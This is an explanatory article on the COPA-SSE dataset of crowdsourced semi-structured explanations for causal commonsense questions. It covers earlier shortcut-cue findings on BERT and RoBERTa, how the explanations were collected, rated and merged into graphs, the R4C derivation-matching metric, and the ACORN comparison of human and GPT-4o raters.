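# COPA-SSE, a dataset of semi-structured explanations for commonsense reasoning from Kentaro Inui's group

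## Why the group collected explanations for commonsense questions

COPA-SSE (Semi-Structured Explanations for COPA) is a public dataset of 9,747 short English explanations for 1,500 questions about everyday causes and effects. Ana Brassard, Benjamin Heinzerling, Pride Kavumba and Kentaro Inui presented it in 2022 at LREC, a conference on language resources. All four were affiliated with both Tohoku University in Japan and the artificial intelligence center of RIKEN, a Japanese national research institute. Each explanation consists of one or more statements about how the world works. Paid online workers wrote the explanations, and other workers rated them.

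The questions come from the Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA), a test of causal common sense that Melissa Roemmele, Cosmin Bejan and Andrew Gordon published in 2011. Each question has a premise and two alternatives, and the task is to pick the more plausible cause or effect of the premise. Gordon gives an example on the test's official page, *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)*. The premise is that a man broke his toe, and the possible causes are that he got a hole in his sock or that he dropped a hammer on his foot.

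COPA has 1,000 such questions, 500 for developing a system and 500 for testing it, and guessing gets 50% right. The wrong alternatives were the hardest part to write. Roemmele and Gordon (2024), in *From Test-Taking to Test-Making*, recall that a wrong alternative had to relate to the premise in meaning or in time without being a clear cause or effect of it, so that a system could not succeed just by knowing which words tend to occur together. Entrants in a 2012 competition got 60 to 65% right. The best system of 2019 scored close to 85%, and by 2024 Roemmele and Gordon measured 97.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B. The experiments that led to COPA-SSE used models from before that last jump, so their scores are out of date, but the experiments are still of interest because they showed that a model's score revealed little about how the model had reached it.

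### High scores for the wrong reason

Three of the four COPA-SSE authors had already taken COPA apart in an earlier study. Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues (2019), in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, examined how BERT and RoBERTa, two language models of roughly 350 million parameters each, got their answers. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to solve simple mental tasks but was in fact responding to involuntary signals from its handler.)

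The group first trained RoBERTa on the pairs of alternatives without the premise. If the event is unknown, there is no way to tell whether a hole in a sock or a dropped hammer is the more likely cause. Accuracy should therefore have stayed at 50%, but it averaged 59.6% over three runs.

Single words accounted for at least part of the surplus. For each word, the group counted the questions in which only one alternative contains it, then calculated how often that alternative is correct. The word "a" appears in only one alternative in 106 of the 500 training questions, and that alternative is correct in 57.5% of them. "The" appears in only one alternative in 85 questions, and that alternative is correct in only 38.8% of them, so choosing the alternative without "the" works better than choosing the one with "a". Researchers use the term "superficial cue" for a pattern like this, which predicts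 the answer without any understanding of the question.

The group then sorted the 500 test questions, counting a question as easy if RoBERTa had answered it correctly without the premise in all three runs. That gave 190 easy questions, which presumably contain cues, and 310 hard ones. BERT, trained normally with the premises, got 83.9% of the easy questions and 71.9% of the hard ones right. The best older method, which used statistics of word co-occurrence, scored 75.3% and 69.0%, so BERT's lead was 8.6 points on the easy questions but only 2.9 on the hard ones. The sorting is rough, since a lucky guess can make a question "easy" and some hard questions contain cue words that point to the wrong alternative. Still, a model that didn't use cues should have scored about the same on both sets.

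Balanced COPA fixed this by adding a mirrored version of every training question. One original question is why a woman hummed to herself. The correct answer is that she was in a good mood, and the wrong alternative is that she was nervous. In the mirrored question, the woman trembled and the alternatives are the same, but the correct answer is that she was nervous. Every word in the alternatives, such as the "a" in "a good mood", therefore appears equally often in right and wrong answers across the pair, so its presence doesn't indicate which alternative is correct. Five fluent English speakers wrote the 500 mirrored questions, which were added to the original 1,000 to make the 1,500 that COPA-SSE explains.

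The figures below show how retraining on the mirrored questions changed the percentage of correct answers on the original test questions, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Training questions | All (500) | Easy (190) | Hard (310) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | COPA | 76.5 | 83.9 | 71.9 |
| BERT | Balanced COPA | 74.5 | 74.7 | 74.4 |
| RoBERTa | COPA | 87.7 | 91.6 | 85.3 |
| RoBERTa | Balanced COPA | 89.0 | 88.9 | 89.0 |

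BERT's gap nearly disappeared, mostly because it lost nine points on the easy questions. It gained 2.5 points on the hard ones, about as much as the spread between runs. The balanced training set is also twice the size of the original. When the group cut it to 500 questions, the hard-question scores were 72.8% for BERT and 85.4% for RoBERTa, barely above the scores with ordinary COPA. So mirroring seems to have removed a shortcut more than it taught the models anything new. Even without the shortcut, though, BERT got about three in four questions right, which is why the title says "can be Clever".

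Mirroring balances the words of the alternatives alone, but a model can still take a shortcut by matching those words against the premise. Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, looked for such cues by shuffling the words inside each alternative. For example, "She was certain she had the flu", the cause of a cancelled party, became "She had was she the certain flu", which no longer states a cause. RoBERTa still chose correctly 78% of the time. They then trained RoBERTa on samples of 8 to 100 questions. It got 82 to 88% right on the questions that most models could solve in shuffled form, and 54 to 58% on the rest, not far above chance.

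Some of that 78% may reflect real knowledge, since a hammer in one alternative and a toe in the premise are related for a reason, even when the words are jumbled. But COPA's creators had tried to make word association useless for answering the questions, and a test that rewards it can't be used to distinguish association from causal reasoning.

*COPA-SSE* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2022) starts from the problem that a right answer is weak evidence of reasoning. One response is to require the model to explain its answer as well. A model can still write a sensible explanation that played no part in its choice, and researchers call an explanation faithful only if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Even so, it is harder to produce a good explanation than a right answer by counting the word "a". Training models to explain their answers, and evaluating the results, requires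 good human examples.

### Free text or a knowledge graph

One way to get examples is to ask people. Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) did this for CommonsenseQA, another multiple-choice test, in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*. Their workers saw a question with its correct answer, highlighted the words that mattered and wrote a short justification in their own words. For a question about what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, the answer was "have fun", and a worker explained that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time. The resulting dataset is CoS-E (Common Sense Explanations).

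Free-text explanations can cover any situation a person can describe, but their quality is hard to control. For CoS-E, Rajani and colleagues set up their web form to reject explanations that were shorter than four words or merely copied the question or an answer choice. They later deleted stock phrases saying that the answer was the only obvious option. Only one worker explained each question, and they acknowledged that many explanations remained noisy. When one of the COPA-SSE authors read 1,200 random CoS-E explanations, only a small fraction seemed relevant and thorough enough. This preliminary check helps explain why Brassard and colleagues collected new explanations, but it is weak evidence of CoS-E's overall quality because it relied on one reader and they don't report the fraction.

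The alternative is to assemble explanations from facts that others have already collected and cleaned. The usual source is ConceptNet, a graph of general knowledge in which labeled links join words and phrases (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016, *ConceptNet 5.5*). Each link is a triple of head, relation and tail. For example, (dog, HasA, tail) records that a dog has a tail. The relation must be one of 36, including Causes, UsedFor and PartOf. Version 5.5 contained over 21 million links, drawn from volunteers' contributions, online games, dictionaries and other databases. In this approach, an explanation is a path through the graph from the question to the answer.

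This only works if the graph contains the right facts, and often it does not. In *COMET-ATOMIC 2020*, Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020) counted 3.4 million English triples in a later version of ConceptNet. About 90% were taxonomic or lexical, such as that a mango is a fruit or that two words are synonyms. Such links are little help in working out what happens when a flashlight dies. The remaining commonsense triples were fairly accurate, with crowdworkers accepting 88.6% of a sample as true or likely. Hwang and colleagues concluded that no graph built by hand will ever cover every situation a language system has to handle.

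Brassard and colleagues illustrate the gap with a COPA question that asks what happened as a result of a flashlight being dead. The correct alternative is "I replaced the batteries." One of them searched ConceptNet by hand for a path that would explain this and could not find a meaningful one between "battery" and "replace". A chain of links does join the two concepts, but the facts along it are too irrelevant to explain the answer. The example shows that a concept can be in the graph without a usable explanation, although a single hand-picked case cannot show how often this happens.

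### Free wording with fixed links

Brassard and colleagues combined the two approaches in what they call semi-structured explanations. Workers wrote the head and tail of each statement freely and picked the relation between them from a list based on ConceptNet's. In an example from the researchers' slides on the dataset, the question is why someone cut a foot on the floor, and the answer is that the tile was cracked. One worker's explanation corresponds to two triples, (cracked tiles, MadeOf, sharp edges) and (sharp edges, CapableOf, cutting foot). The phrase "cracked tiles" doesn't have to be in ConceptNet. Picking from a fixed list of relations encourages workers to state facts rather than make remarks such as "this is the obvious choice".

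The format follows from the authors' working definition of an explanation, "a minimal set of relevant common sense statements" that coherently connects the question and the answer. They acknowledge that scholars dispute what makes an explanation good. In their example, the premise is that the opening credits finished playing, and the effect is that the film began. The single statement that opening credits play before a film is enough to connect them. The flashlight path doesn't meet the definition because it is neither minimal nor relevant.

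The definition does not mention the wrong alternative, so an explanation can satisfy it by showing why a cracked tile would cut a foot, without showing why a wet tile would not. A contrastive explanation, which shows why the right alternative is better than the wrong one, would take workers more effort to write. Some CoS-E workers had written something similar when they justified an answer by eliminating the others, which Rajani and colleagues took as a sign of how difficult the questions were.

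The closest existing dataset was *ExplaGraphs* (Saha, Yadav and colleagues, 2021), which also joined freely worded concepts with relations based on ConceptNet's, but for debates. Given a belief, such as that factory farming should be banned, and an argument, a model decides whether the argument supports or counters the belief and draws a graph to explain why. Saha and colleagues set much stricter rules for the graphs. Each graph needed three to eight links, no concept could exceed three words, and all the links had to form one connected graph without loops. Workers checked the graphs and repaired the faulty ones over several rounds until 90% passed. Brassard and colleagues gave their workers more freedom because trial runs suggested that strict rules could make explanations unnatural or less informative.

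### What the explanations were for

The group offers each explanation in COPA-SSE as an example of what a system should retrieve or write when given that question, not as a way to enlarge ConceptNet. They name two kinds of system that could learn from such examples.

The first kind writes text. Rajani and colleagues built CAGE (Commonsense Auto-Generated Explanations) to use CoS-E. One language model learns from the human explanations to write its own from a question and its answer choices. A second model then reads the question and the generated explanation and picks an answer. In 2019 this raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA's development questions from 63.8% to 72.6%, so even noisy explanations helped somewhat. Human explanations raised accuracy to 89.8%, but that figure overstates their value. The people who wrote them knew the correct answer, and a model that saw the explanation and the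 choices without the question still reached 84.5%, so an explanation can give the answer away without explaining much. COPA-SSE's workers also saw which alternative was correct, so giving their explanations to a model at test time would probably cause the same problem.

The second kind of system reasons over a graph. The best of these at the time was *QA-GNN* (Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues, 2021). It looks up the concepts of a question and a candidate answer in ConceptNet and retrieves the nodes on short paths between them. A language model scores each node for relevance, and a graph neural network, which passes numerical messages along the links, then helps to score the candidate. Much of what the system retrieves is irrelevant. With paths of up to three links, the retrieved subgraph averages more than 400 nodes. Yasunaga and colleagues limited paths to two links and kept the 200 most relevant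 nodes. Brassard and colleagues saw their own explanations, once merged into small graphs, as ideal versions of the subgraph such a system should retrieve, and so as training data for the retrieval and scoring steps.

Brassard and colleagues acknowledge that graph-based systems already trailed the best language models in 2022. Their appeal was that a person could inspect their inner workings. In one example, Yasunaga and colleagues followed the strongest connections in QA-GNN from "elevator" and "basement" to "building" and on to the correct answer, "office building", a path that resembles a line of thought.

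Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GNN is a Counter?*, give strong reason to distrust that reading. They pruned QA-GNN and two similar systems to see which parts the accuracy depended on, and found that they could remove the numerical descriptions of what each node stands for. They then built a replacement that does little more than add up links, weighted by the type of link and by whether its ends belong to the question or the answer. With about 3,000 trainable parameters to QA-GNN's 2.8 million, it beat the elaborate systems on CommonsenseQA and on a second test, OpenBookQA. If the graph component does as well without information about which node is the elevator, the path from elevator to office building is poor evidence of how the system reasons.

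This weakens the claim that graph-based reasoners were interpretable, but it also gives a reason to want a dataset like COPA-SSE. A system that learns only from right and wrong answers can learn just to count links if counting is enough. Human-made graphs would also give it examples of which facts bear on the question. Brassard and colleagues named more interpretable graph-based systems as the main goal of their further work, but they did not test in the 2022 paper whether the explanations lead to such systems.

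## How the explanations were written, rated and joined into graphs

Brassard and colleagues hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to write and rate the explanations. A program then merged the explanations for each question into a graph.

### Writing statements with a menu

Workers saw a Balanced COPA question and its two alternatives, with the correct one marked. A row below the question had a text box for the head, a drop-down menu of relations, and a text box for the tail. Because workers knew the answer, they could not defend the wrong alternative by mistake, but their explanations could also reveal the correct one.

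The menu listed some of ConceptNet's relations, which the group had reworded in plain English for people who didn't know the graph. UsedFor, for example, appeared as "is used for". The group stored each statement as a readable sentence and a triple with the original ConceptNet label, so a worker who entered "an apple is a fruit" also produced (an apple, IsA, fruit). The menu wording didn't change to agree with the head, which is why the dataset contains sentences like "Paper clips is used for keeping documents together."

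Workers could add rows, and the group encouraged but did not require them to write several statements. The tail of one statement did not have to match the head of the next, so a worker could enter "the act of eating a sweet fruit" as a tail and never use the phrase again. Overly long phrases were still rare because most workers followed the simple examples they had seen.

*Reward Engineering for Generating Semi-structured Explanation* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2023) gives an example that shows the effect of this freedom. A man woke up late and, as a result, missed a dentist appointment. The worker wrote that the man was sleepy, that sleepiness causes oversleeping and that oversleeping causes missing events, and then added (a dentist appointment, HasProperty, an event). A person can follow this, but a program that matches only identical phrases can't connect "sleepy" to "sleepiness" or "missing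 events" to "an event". IsA would also fit better than HasProperty in the last triple, because an appointment is a kind of event. The menu limits workers to ConceptNet's relations but doesn't ensure that they use them as ConceptNet does.

### Rating the explanations

Five other workers rated each explanation. In each task, a worker saw one question with five explanations and gave each explanation one to five stars. Workers were instructed to rate relevant, more detailed statements highly and uninformative or nonsensical ones low.

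At the end of the task, the first explanation appeared again as a control. If a worker's two ratings of it differed by more than one star, Brassard and colleagues ignored that worker's ratings but still accepted the work. They allowed a one-star difference because people can change their minds about the first explanation after seeing the others. When the ratings differed by one star, they kept the later one.

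This is a fairly weak filter. Of the 25 possible pairs of ratings, 13 differ by at most one star, so someone who picked stars at random would pass 52% of the time. Someone who gave everything three stars would always pass. Each explanation has five raters, which limits the effect of any one careless worker.

The ratings are in the dataset's public repository, which has one file for the 1,000 development questions, original and mirrored, and another for the 500 test questions. The question numbers match those of Balanced COPA, and each question comes with a list of its explanations. The first question has the premise "My body cast a shadow over the grass", and the correct cause is that the sun was rising, not that the grass was cut. (In the mirrored question, which appears in *Learning to Learn to be Right for the Right Reasons* (2021), the garden looked well-groomed and the cut grass is the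 correct cause.) This is the first explanation that Brassard and colleagues list for it, without the identification codes:

| Field | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| text | The explanation as a sentence | Sunrise causes casted shadows. |
| triples | The same statement as a triple | (sunrise, Causes, casted shadows) |
| all-ratings | Every rating it received | 1, 3, 3, 4, 3 |
| filtered-ratings | Ratings left after the control | 3, 3, 4, 3 |
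| filtered-avg-rating | Average of the filtered ratings | 3.25 |
| worker-avg | Average rating of all this writer's explanations | 3.58 |

The worker who gave one star had failed the control, so the average excludes that rating and is (3 + 3 + 4 + 3) / 4 = 3.25 instead of 2.8. The rating was excluded because the worker was inconsistent, not because it was far from the others. The file has both lists, so anyone who prefers a different rule can recalculate the average.

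A footnote in the paper lists this explanation's rating as 3.6, which doesn't match either average but does match the writer's overall average of 3.58 after rounding. The footnote may give the writer's average by mistake, though Brassard and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

### Inviting the best writers back

After the first round, only 38% of the explanations had an average rating of 3.5 or higher. To get more good ones, the group invited back workers whose explanations had averaged more than 3.5 stars over ten or more explanations. The number of new explanations depended on how well the first five had done:

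- If all five were below 3.5, the group collected four more.
- If one was above 3.5, they collected two more.
- If two were above 3.5, they collected one more.

The rule seems to aim for about three good explanations per question. New explanations went through the same rating process as the old ones.

The finished dataset has up to nine explanations per question, each from a different worker. The first round's five per question make up 7,500 of the 9,747 explanations, so about 2,250 must have come from the second round if the group discarded none. The share with 3.5 stars or more rose to 44%, so roughly 64% of the new explanations must have reached 3.5, even though they were for questions that the first writers had often explained badly. Choosing writers by their past ratings evidently worked, at least in that those writers were rated well again.

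By the end, 98% of the questions had at least one explanation with an average rating of 3.5 stars or more, leaving about 30 without one. The 98% probably slightly overstates how many questions have an explanation that good, because an average of five or fewer ratings is imprecise and the highest of six or seven such averages will often be too high.

Workers earned $0.30 per explanation in the first round and $0.40 in the second. Raters earned $0.30 per task, which covered five explanations and the control. Five people rated each explanation, so the ratings cost about $0.30 per explanation. The total cost was $8,651.16, including Amazon's fees but not the trial runs.

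All workers had to be in the United States or Great Britain and have at least 500 accepted tasks and an acceptance rate of at least 98%. The location rule may not have helped much. Brassard (2025), in the doctoral dissertation *Diagnostic Evaluation of LLMs’ Commonsense Reasoning Abilities*, describes dropping it from a later project because it needlessly excluded skilled and motivated people.

Brassard reports that 61% of the explanations consist of a single statement, 26% of two, 9% of three, 3% of four and 2% of five or more, with a maximum of ten.

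For ExplaGraphs, a similar dataset about debates, Saha and colleagues tested quality by showing a checker only the belief and the graph, and asking them to infer whether the unseen argument supported or countered the belief. This measures whether an explanation carries enough information to lead someone to the answer, whereas a star rating records only how good the explanation seemed. COPA-SSE's procedure was simpler, and it kept the failed attempts in the dataset alongside the better ones.

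### Merging explanations into graphs

A single explanation may cover only part of the link between question and answer, and different workers often use different words for the same thing. Brassard and colleagues therefore combined all the explanations for a question into one graph, in which each head or tail is a node and each relation is an edge.

To find nodes with similar meanings, they used a tool from Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, that turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of two texts with vectors *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them:

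*s* = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The similarity *s* is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If *s* was above 0.85, the program merged the two nodes, as with "shadow" and "shadows" (0.93). If *s* was between 0.60 and 0.85, it kept both nodes and linked them with a RelatedTo edge, as with "sun" and "under the sun" (0.76).

The paper gives the condition for linking as 0.60 > *s* ≥ 0.85, which no number can meet, and Brassard repeats it in the dissertation. The inequality signs are reversed, as the example with a similarity of 0.76 shows.

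The question about the foot cut on a cracked tile shows what merging can add. On a conference poster, Brassard and colleagues give two more explanations besides the one about sharp edges. In one, a tile can crack, cracking can cut, and cutting is capable of "cutting foot". The other is just "Cracked tile is sharp." The two longer explanations share the node "cutting foot", and the short one can be joined to them by linking "cracked tile" with "cracked tiles".

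Each edge also has a weight. An edge that a worker wrote gets the average rating of the explanation it came from, and if the same edge occurs in several explanations, the program adds their averages together. An automatic RelatedTo edge gets 1.0. The graph for the shadow question begins with these edges:

| Head | Relation | Tail | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| sunrise | Causes | casted shadows | 3.25 |
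| sunrise | RelatedTo | sun | 1.0 |
| casted shadows | RelatedTo | the shadow | 1.0 |
| sun rising | HasProperty | bringing light | 4.25 |
| sun rising | RelatedTo | a sun raising | 1.0 |

The 3.25 is the average calculated above, and the 4.25 belongs to another explanation. "Sun rising" and "a sun raising" mean the same thing, but they stayed separate because their similarity was not above 0.85.

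Brassard and colleagues suggest reading the weights as the importance or relevance that people gave each edge, compared with the other explanations for that question. The weights measure this only roughly. An edge that occurs in two explanations with two stars each has a weight of 4.0, more than an edge from a single explanation with 3.5 stars. Raters also judged whole explanations, so a pointless statement in a good explanation gets the same weight as the one that explains the answer.

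Some graphs remain in separate pieces because workers could phrase each statement as they liked. This is a drawback for the graph-based systems the group had in mind, since a graph neural network can't pass messages between the pieces. It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Brassard did not use the merged graphs in the dissertation.

### Good and bad explanations

The highest-rated explanations tend to be detailed and to connect the question explicitly to the answer. One is about the dead flashlight, for which ConceptNet had no meaningful path between "battery" and "replace". The worker wrote that flashlights use batteries and that batteries create power, then added the missing step: "Replacing batteries is a way of restoring power."

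Raters sometimes gave high ratings to explanations that were less minimal than the paper's definition calls for. In another question, a woman noticed a pleasant smell, and it reminded her of her childhood. One top-rated explanation goes from the smell to happiness, then to nostalgia, then back to a smell, and finally to her childhood.

The lowest-rated examples in the paper fail in different ways. To explain why the speaker sang along when their favorite song came on the radio, a worker wrote "This is a symbol of simple", which is incoherent. For a question in which the rain subsided and someone went for a walk, the explanation was "The rain has a fresh smell", which is sensible but doesn't explain why the person waited for the rain to stop. When a girl was no longer lonely because she had made a new friend, a worker wrote "Making is motivated by loneliness." The worker seems to have treated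 "made" as a separate concept, and the explanation omits the friend, who is the reason the girl was no longer lonely.

All three fit the required format of head, relation and tail, so the format alone doesn't keep out nonsense. It doesn't prevent repetition either. For a question about why a team lost a game, one explanation was "Their best player being injured causes the team to lose." This is true and relevant, but it only puts "causes" between the answer and the premise, without explaining why losing one player would matter.

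The group kept the weak explanations because they can serve as negative examples for a system learning to tell good explanations from bad. In their slides, Brassard and colleagues take particular interest in explanations that look relevant and thorough but don't actually explain the answer. A system could learn to reject "This is a symbol of simple" from its broken English alone, but it would need some understanding of the question to reject the explanation about the fresh smell of rain.

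The ratings don't show which of these failures an explanation has. A two-star explanation could be garbled, irrelevant or too short. Brassard and colleagues describe the stars as a general estimate of quality and advise against using them to measure any single characteristic, such as relevance or thoroughness, because they didn't define the ratings that way.

Length appears to have had some effect on the ratings. Wold, Øvrelid and Velldal (2023), in *Text-To-KG Alignment*, found that the best-rated explanation for each development question had 2.12 triples on average, compared with about 1.6 for the whole dataset, going by the percentages above. Longer explanations may well be better, but the instructions also told raters to reward detail, so the ratings don't show how much of the difference is due to quality. Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2024), in *ACORN*, later had the best- and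 worst-rated explanations for 250 of the questions rated again, one quality at a time.

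## How to score an explanation, by R4C's method and by quality ratings

COPA-SSE's stars cover only the explanations that its workers rated, so researchers need another way to score a new explanation written by a system. They can measure how closely it matches human-written reference explanations, or have people or a language model rate it.

Kentaro Inui had worked on the matching approach before COPA-SSE. *R4C* (Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui, 2020) added explanations to a reading comprehension (RC) test and proposed a formula for comparing a system's explanations with them. The name is short for "Right for the Right Reasons RC". Naoya Inoue, the first author, also helped create Balanced COPA.

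### Derivations for reading questions

R4C builds on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from several articles. One question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of "Apple". The member is Andrew Wood and the band is Malfunkshun. HotpotQA already required systems to identify the sentences that support an answer, but a sentence can contain more than the answer needs. One supporting sentence states that Malfunkshun was a rock band and that "Return to Olympus" is one of its albums. Only the first fact is relevant, and a system can select the sentence without having used that fact.

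R4C therefore requires a derivation, a minimal explanation in the form of triples. For this question, the derivation includes (Andrew Wood, is a member of, Mother Love Bone) and (Andrew Wood, is lead singer of, Malfunkshun). Writers can use their own words for all three parts of a triple.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk first used the articles to answer the question, choosing from four candidate answers. They then clicked on sentences and wrote triples based on them. Inoue and colleagues accepted only 45 of the 256 people who took a qualification test. They assigned three workers to each question and discarded submissions with a wrong answer.

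To check the development questions, the group showed three qualified workers a question and one derivation and asked whether the derivation alone was enough to answer it. A majority said yes for 95.2% of 7,623 derivations, and the group kept only questions that passed. Two outside experts agreed that 48 of 50 sampled steps followed from their source sentences. The finished dataset has 4,588 questions with three derivations each.

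The 95.2% is slightly too high because readers could sometimes spot the answer without following the reasoning, as the writing instructions required each derivation to contain it. The workers' agreement was low, at 0.263 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. But alpha tends to be low when almost everyone gives the same answer.

### The matching formula

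Let *D* be a system's derivation, *G* a reference, and |*D*| and |*G*| their numbers of steps. A program pairs steps of *D* with steps of *G*, using each step at most once, and gives every pair a similarity *a* between 0 and 1. The alignment score *c* is the highest total that any pairing *A* can reach:

*c*(*D*; *G*) = max over *A* of Σ *a*(*d*, *g*), summed over the pairs (*d*, *g*) in *A*

This is a count of correct steps that allows partial credit. The program calculates it for all three references and keeps the one with the highest score, here called *G*′. Then:

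precision = *c*(*D*; *G*′) / |*D*|

recall = *c*(*D*; *G*′) / |*G*′|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Unneeded steps lower the precision, and missing steps lower the recall. In the paper's example, a system writes three steps and the reference has five. The best pairing has similarities of 0.1, 1.0 and 0.8, which add up to 1.9. Precision is 1.9 / 3 = 0.633, recall is 1.9 / 5 = 0.380, and F1 is 0.475.

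The rule for choosing *G*′ favors long references because *c* is a sum. If a two-step derivation scores 1.7 against a two-step reference and 1.8 against a four-step one, the program picks the longer reference and reports an F1 of 0.60, although the shorter one would have given 0.85.

The similarity of two steps is the average of the similarities of their heads, relations and tails. Inoue and colleagues also calculate separate scores for the entities (heads and tails) and for the relations. They compare phrases by edit distance, adjusted for length. Edit distance is the fewest characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one phrase into the other.

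To test how the number of references affects scores, R4C had qualified workers write new derivations for 100 questions and scored these like a system's output. The full F1 was 69.0% with one reference, 73.2% with two and 75.6% with three. The relation score rose by 14.5 points and the entity score by only 8.0, since people can express the same relation in many ways, such as "is in" and "is located in".

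So competent people lose about a quarter of the score even with three references. The gain from 69.0 to 75.6 is also weaker evidence for the metric than it seems, because adding a reference can never lower the alignment score, even for a bad derivation, and the group measured the gain only on derivations by people.

A simple baseline called CORE got an F1 of 55.4% without reasoning, nearly three-quarters of the human score. It receives the correct supporting sentences, ignores the question, and turns each sentence into a triple of the article's title, the main verb and the phrase that follows. Inoue and colleagues take the 20-point gap between CORE and the human score as a sign that R4C tests more than finding the right sentences. The leaderboard on the *R4C* project page lists only the human score, CORE and a much weaker baseline, all from May 2020, so it doesn't show how the metric ranks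 better systems.

### Would the formula suit COPA-SSE?

R4C and COPA-SSE share an author, a triple format and the aim of testing reasons as well as answers. COPA-SSE is not an extension of R4C, however, and the COPA-SSE paper neither cites R4C nor uses its metric. The datasets differ in several ways that matter for scoring:

| | R4C | COPA-SSE |
|---|---|---|
| Relations | Free text | A menu based on ConceptNet |
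| Source of each statement | A sentence in an article | The writer's general knowledge |
| What writers saw | Articles and four unmarked candidate answers | Two alternatives, with the correct one marked |
| Explanations per question | Three | Up to nine |
| Quality control | Tested writers, and a check that derivations suffice | Star ratings, with weak explanations kept |

The menu of relations would make matching easier because it removes most of the variation in phrasing them, but the lack of a source text would make it harder. R4C's articles limit which facts a derivation can use, so three writers will often pick the same ones. COPA-SSE's writers could use anything they knew, so a good new explanation may resemble none of the existing ones.

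The unchecked references are a bigger problem. R4C's formula uses the score for the closest reference, so a system that wrote "This is a symbol of simple" would get a perfect score if that were one of the references. Researchers could keep only explanations rated 3.5 stars or more. That would leave an average of almost three per question, roughly as many as in R4C, but none for about 30 questions.

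The shadow question shows how edit distance treats wording. In this example, the only reference is (sunrise, Causes, casted shadows), and similarity is 1 minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer phrase. Turning "shadow" into "casted shadows" takes 8 edits, and the longer phrase has 14 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 8/14 = 0.43. Turning "dawn" into "sunrise" takes 7 edits for 7 characters, so the similarity is 0.

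| New explanation | Head | Relation | Tail | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (sunrise, Causes, shadow) | 1 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| (dawn, Causes, shadow) | 0 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| (sunrise, Causes, no shadows) | 1 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.86 |

Replacing "sunrise" with a near-synonym lowers the score by a third of a point, while the explanation that contradicts the reference gets the highest score. The formula allows any measure of similarity, so the sentence vectors that Brassard and colleagues used to merge nodes could replace edit distance. "Dawn" would probably score higher with these vectors, though merging with them still left "sun rising" and "a sun raising" as separate nodes. Han and colleagues later used other graph-matching scores to evaluate models they had trained to write COPA-SSE explanations.

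### What the ratings measure

A human rater knows that dawn and sunrise are the same event, so ratings avoid this problem. But each new explanation costs money to rate, unless a model can learn to predict the ratings. Versions of Google's language model T5 fine-tuned on COPA-SSE's ratings predicted the stars moderately well, with a correlation of 0.58, where 1 would be perfect.

They still reached 0.54 without seeing the question. How well a sentence explains something depends on the question, so this suggests that the stars partly reflect surface qualities such as grammar and length. It doesn't prove that raters ignored the question, because many explanations repeat its main words, as in "Their best player being injured causes the team to lose", and a model can guess the question from such a sentence.

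For *ACORN*, Brassard and colleagues collected 3,500 explanations for Balanced COPA and CommonsenseQA and had five people rate each one on eight criteria. They hand-picked the 28 raters after a qualification test with 700 participants. The criteria included an overall rating of one to five stars, whether the explanation was well written, how much new information it gave, and whether it was contrastive, meaning that it showed why the other alternative was worse.

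Of the 3,500 explanations, 500 were COPA-SSE's best- and worst-rated ones for 250 questions. GPT-3.5 rewrote 250 COPA-SSE explanations to make them more fluent, with instructions not to improve anything else. For comparison, the group had GPT-3.5 answer and explain Balanced COPA questions itself and collected new explanations from hand-picked writers, whom they told to focus on the key difference between the alternatives. These are the average ratings, with new information on a scale from 0 to 3:

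| Explanations | Overall stars | Well written | New information | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA-SSE | 2.38 | 45% | 0.84 | 2% |
| COPA-SSE, made fluent | 2.81 | 82% | 0.85 | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.21 | 100% | 1.75 | 95% |
| New human | 4.32 | 97% | 1.94 | 95% |

Half of the sample consists of the worst explanation for each question, so the 2.38 is not an average for COPA-SSE as a whole. But only 2% of the entire sample was contrastive, so the worst explanations can't alone explain the lack of contrast. COPA-SSE's definition of an explanation didn't require it. One of the new explanations does include contrast. It explains why a man was bitten by mosquitoes because he had gone camping, not because he had fallen asleep on his couch. The writer noted that mosquitoes are common in the woods but rare indoors, where the couch is.

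Better grammar raised the overall rating by only about 0.4 stars, so most of the gap between these and the newer explanations must have another cause. When the group trained a model to predict the overall rating from the other criteria, new information accounted for 58% of its predictive power, factual accuracy for 20%, good writing for 7% and contrast for 4%. These figures don't isolate the effect of each quality, because they cover all 3,500 explanations and good explanations tend to do well on everything. But they suggest that these raters, who had detailed guidelines, cared more about content than the original raters seem to have, judging by the T5 result.

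GPT-3.5's explanations also failed in different ways from those in COPA-SSE. Asked why a woman woke up, it rejected her husband's snoring as the cause and wrote that "taking sleeping pills is a direct cause of awakening". Raters found this well written, relevant and contrastive, but false, and gave it one star.

### Language models as raters

*ACORN*'s main purpose was to test whether language models could rate explanations. When Brassard and colleagues replaced one of the five human raters with GPT-4o, the raters' average agreement rose slightly, from 0.570 to 0.587. GPT-4o therefore agreed with the human raters at least as much as they agreed with one another.

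Replacing the whole panel worked less well. Across the eight criteria, GPT-4o's ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.72 with the human majority. The best model's correlation was 0.93 for whether an explanation was contrastive but only 0.54 for whether it contained unnecessary information. A model also added little to a small panel. With two people and a model, the correlation with the original five-person majority was 0.83, compared with 0.89 for three people. This comparison favors people, because the third person's votes helped determine the majority. The group recommended using models during development and for filtering, and people for the final evaluation.

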